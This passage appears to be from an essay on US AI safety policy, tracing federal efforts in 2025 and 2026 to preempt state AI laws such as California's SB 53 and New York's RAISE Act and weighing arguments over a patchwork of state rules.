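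Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill in late 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on that list. It could not cancel a state law, which would take a court ruling or federal legislation. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

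By June 2026, supporters of preemption in the House were offering federal duties in exchange for it. For three years, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized". State attorneys general would have had the power to enforce the new national standards.

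The draft took much of its content from the states. It used California's revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Its penalties went up to $1 million a day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption.

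The Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan identifies them as Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their plan would have let the government block the release of some unsafe models, though a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

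| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Public safety frameworks, outside audits and daily fines | Most Democrats withheld support |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the details unsettled | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and government power to block models | Talks stalled by the end of the month |

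The November elections changed the balance again by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so voters gave the new majority no clear mandate on it. Trump can still veto what the majority passes, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced.

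### The case against state rules

Opponents argue that the harm a rule does includes the products companies never build because of it. A start-up that has to hire lawyers before it has customers can afford fewer engineers. Legislators may also be guarding against disasters that would never happen, while delaying medicines and other benefits that AI could bring much sooner.

The patchwork argument is about who should make AI rules. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Trump argued in his order that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups and that some state laws reached beyond the state's own borders. Trahan's office argued more mildly that safety standards "can be better implemented at the federal level".

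Opponents also see AI as a race with China. They argue that if state reviews delay American developers by months, Chinese companies could take their customers and the Chinese military could gain an advantage. Chinese developers would then have more say over how safe the world's most widely used models are, which would defeat the purpose of the American rules.

These arguments are weaker against the existing safety laws than against stricter ones. The three state laws are similar, their heaviest duties do not apply to start-ups, and publishing a framework should not delay a model by months. The Massachusetts proposal for outside reviews every 120 days would differ substantially from the other states' laws and might slow some releases. Whether the delay would be worth it depends on how dangerous the models are, which the reviews are meant to assess.

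### Did the attacks weaken the laws or strengthen them?

Most of this opposition was not self-undermining feedback, because it came before the laws took effect. The House voted for the moratorium before any of the three states had enacted its safety law, and Leading the Future began a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Even the executive order came three weeks before SB 53 took effect. Companies and politicians were therefore probably trying to prevent the stricter laws that might follow.

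The pressure may have weakened the laws slightly. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only on the condition that legislators weaken it. But the industry had begun lobbying in New York well before Trump's order, so the order may have made little difference. The pressure may also have kept other legislators from introducing bills, though such decisions leave no record.

In Congress, the attacks seem to have had the opposite effect. Supporters of preemption offered nothing in 2025, then transparency rules in June 2026, and a power to block models by September. Federal negotiators could copy the text of state laws and treat them as a minimum to improve on. But AI also became more capable over those months, and AI developers disclosed serious security incidents, so Congress might have moved towards stronger rules anyway.

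The fight also brought in defenders whom the safety laws had not attracted on their own. Attorneys general enforce state AI laws and would lose authority under a broad ban. Governors dislike federal limits on their power on any subject. Unions want states to remain free to regulate AI in hiring and at work, and labour groups were among the critics of the June draft. The 2025 moratorium threatened all of these groups at once, as well as musicians who wanted control of their voices and parents' groups that wanted protection for children.

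Most of these groups were defending the states' right to regulate, and few were particularly interested in reports on catastrophic risk. A narrower federal bill could therefore divide them. The June draft already left states free to regulate how people use AI, which would protect many of the laws that unions and parents care about. It also let attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Patashnik recommends splitting an opposing coalition to protect a reform, but a reform's opponents can use the same method to remove it. If Congress satisfied the other groups, the state safety laws would depend on the support of the safety organisations and of whichever AI companies still preferred the state laws to a federal one.
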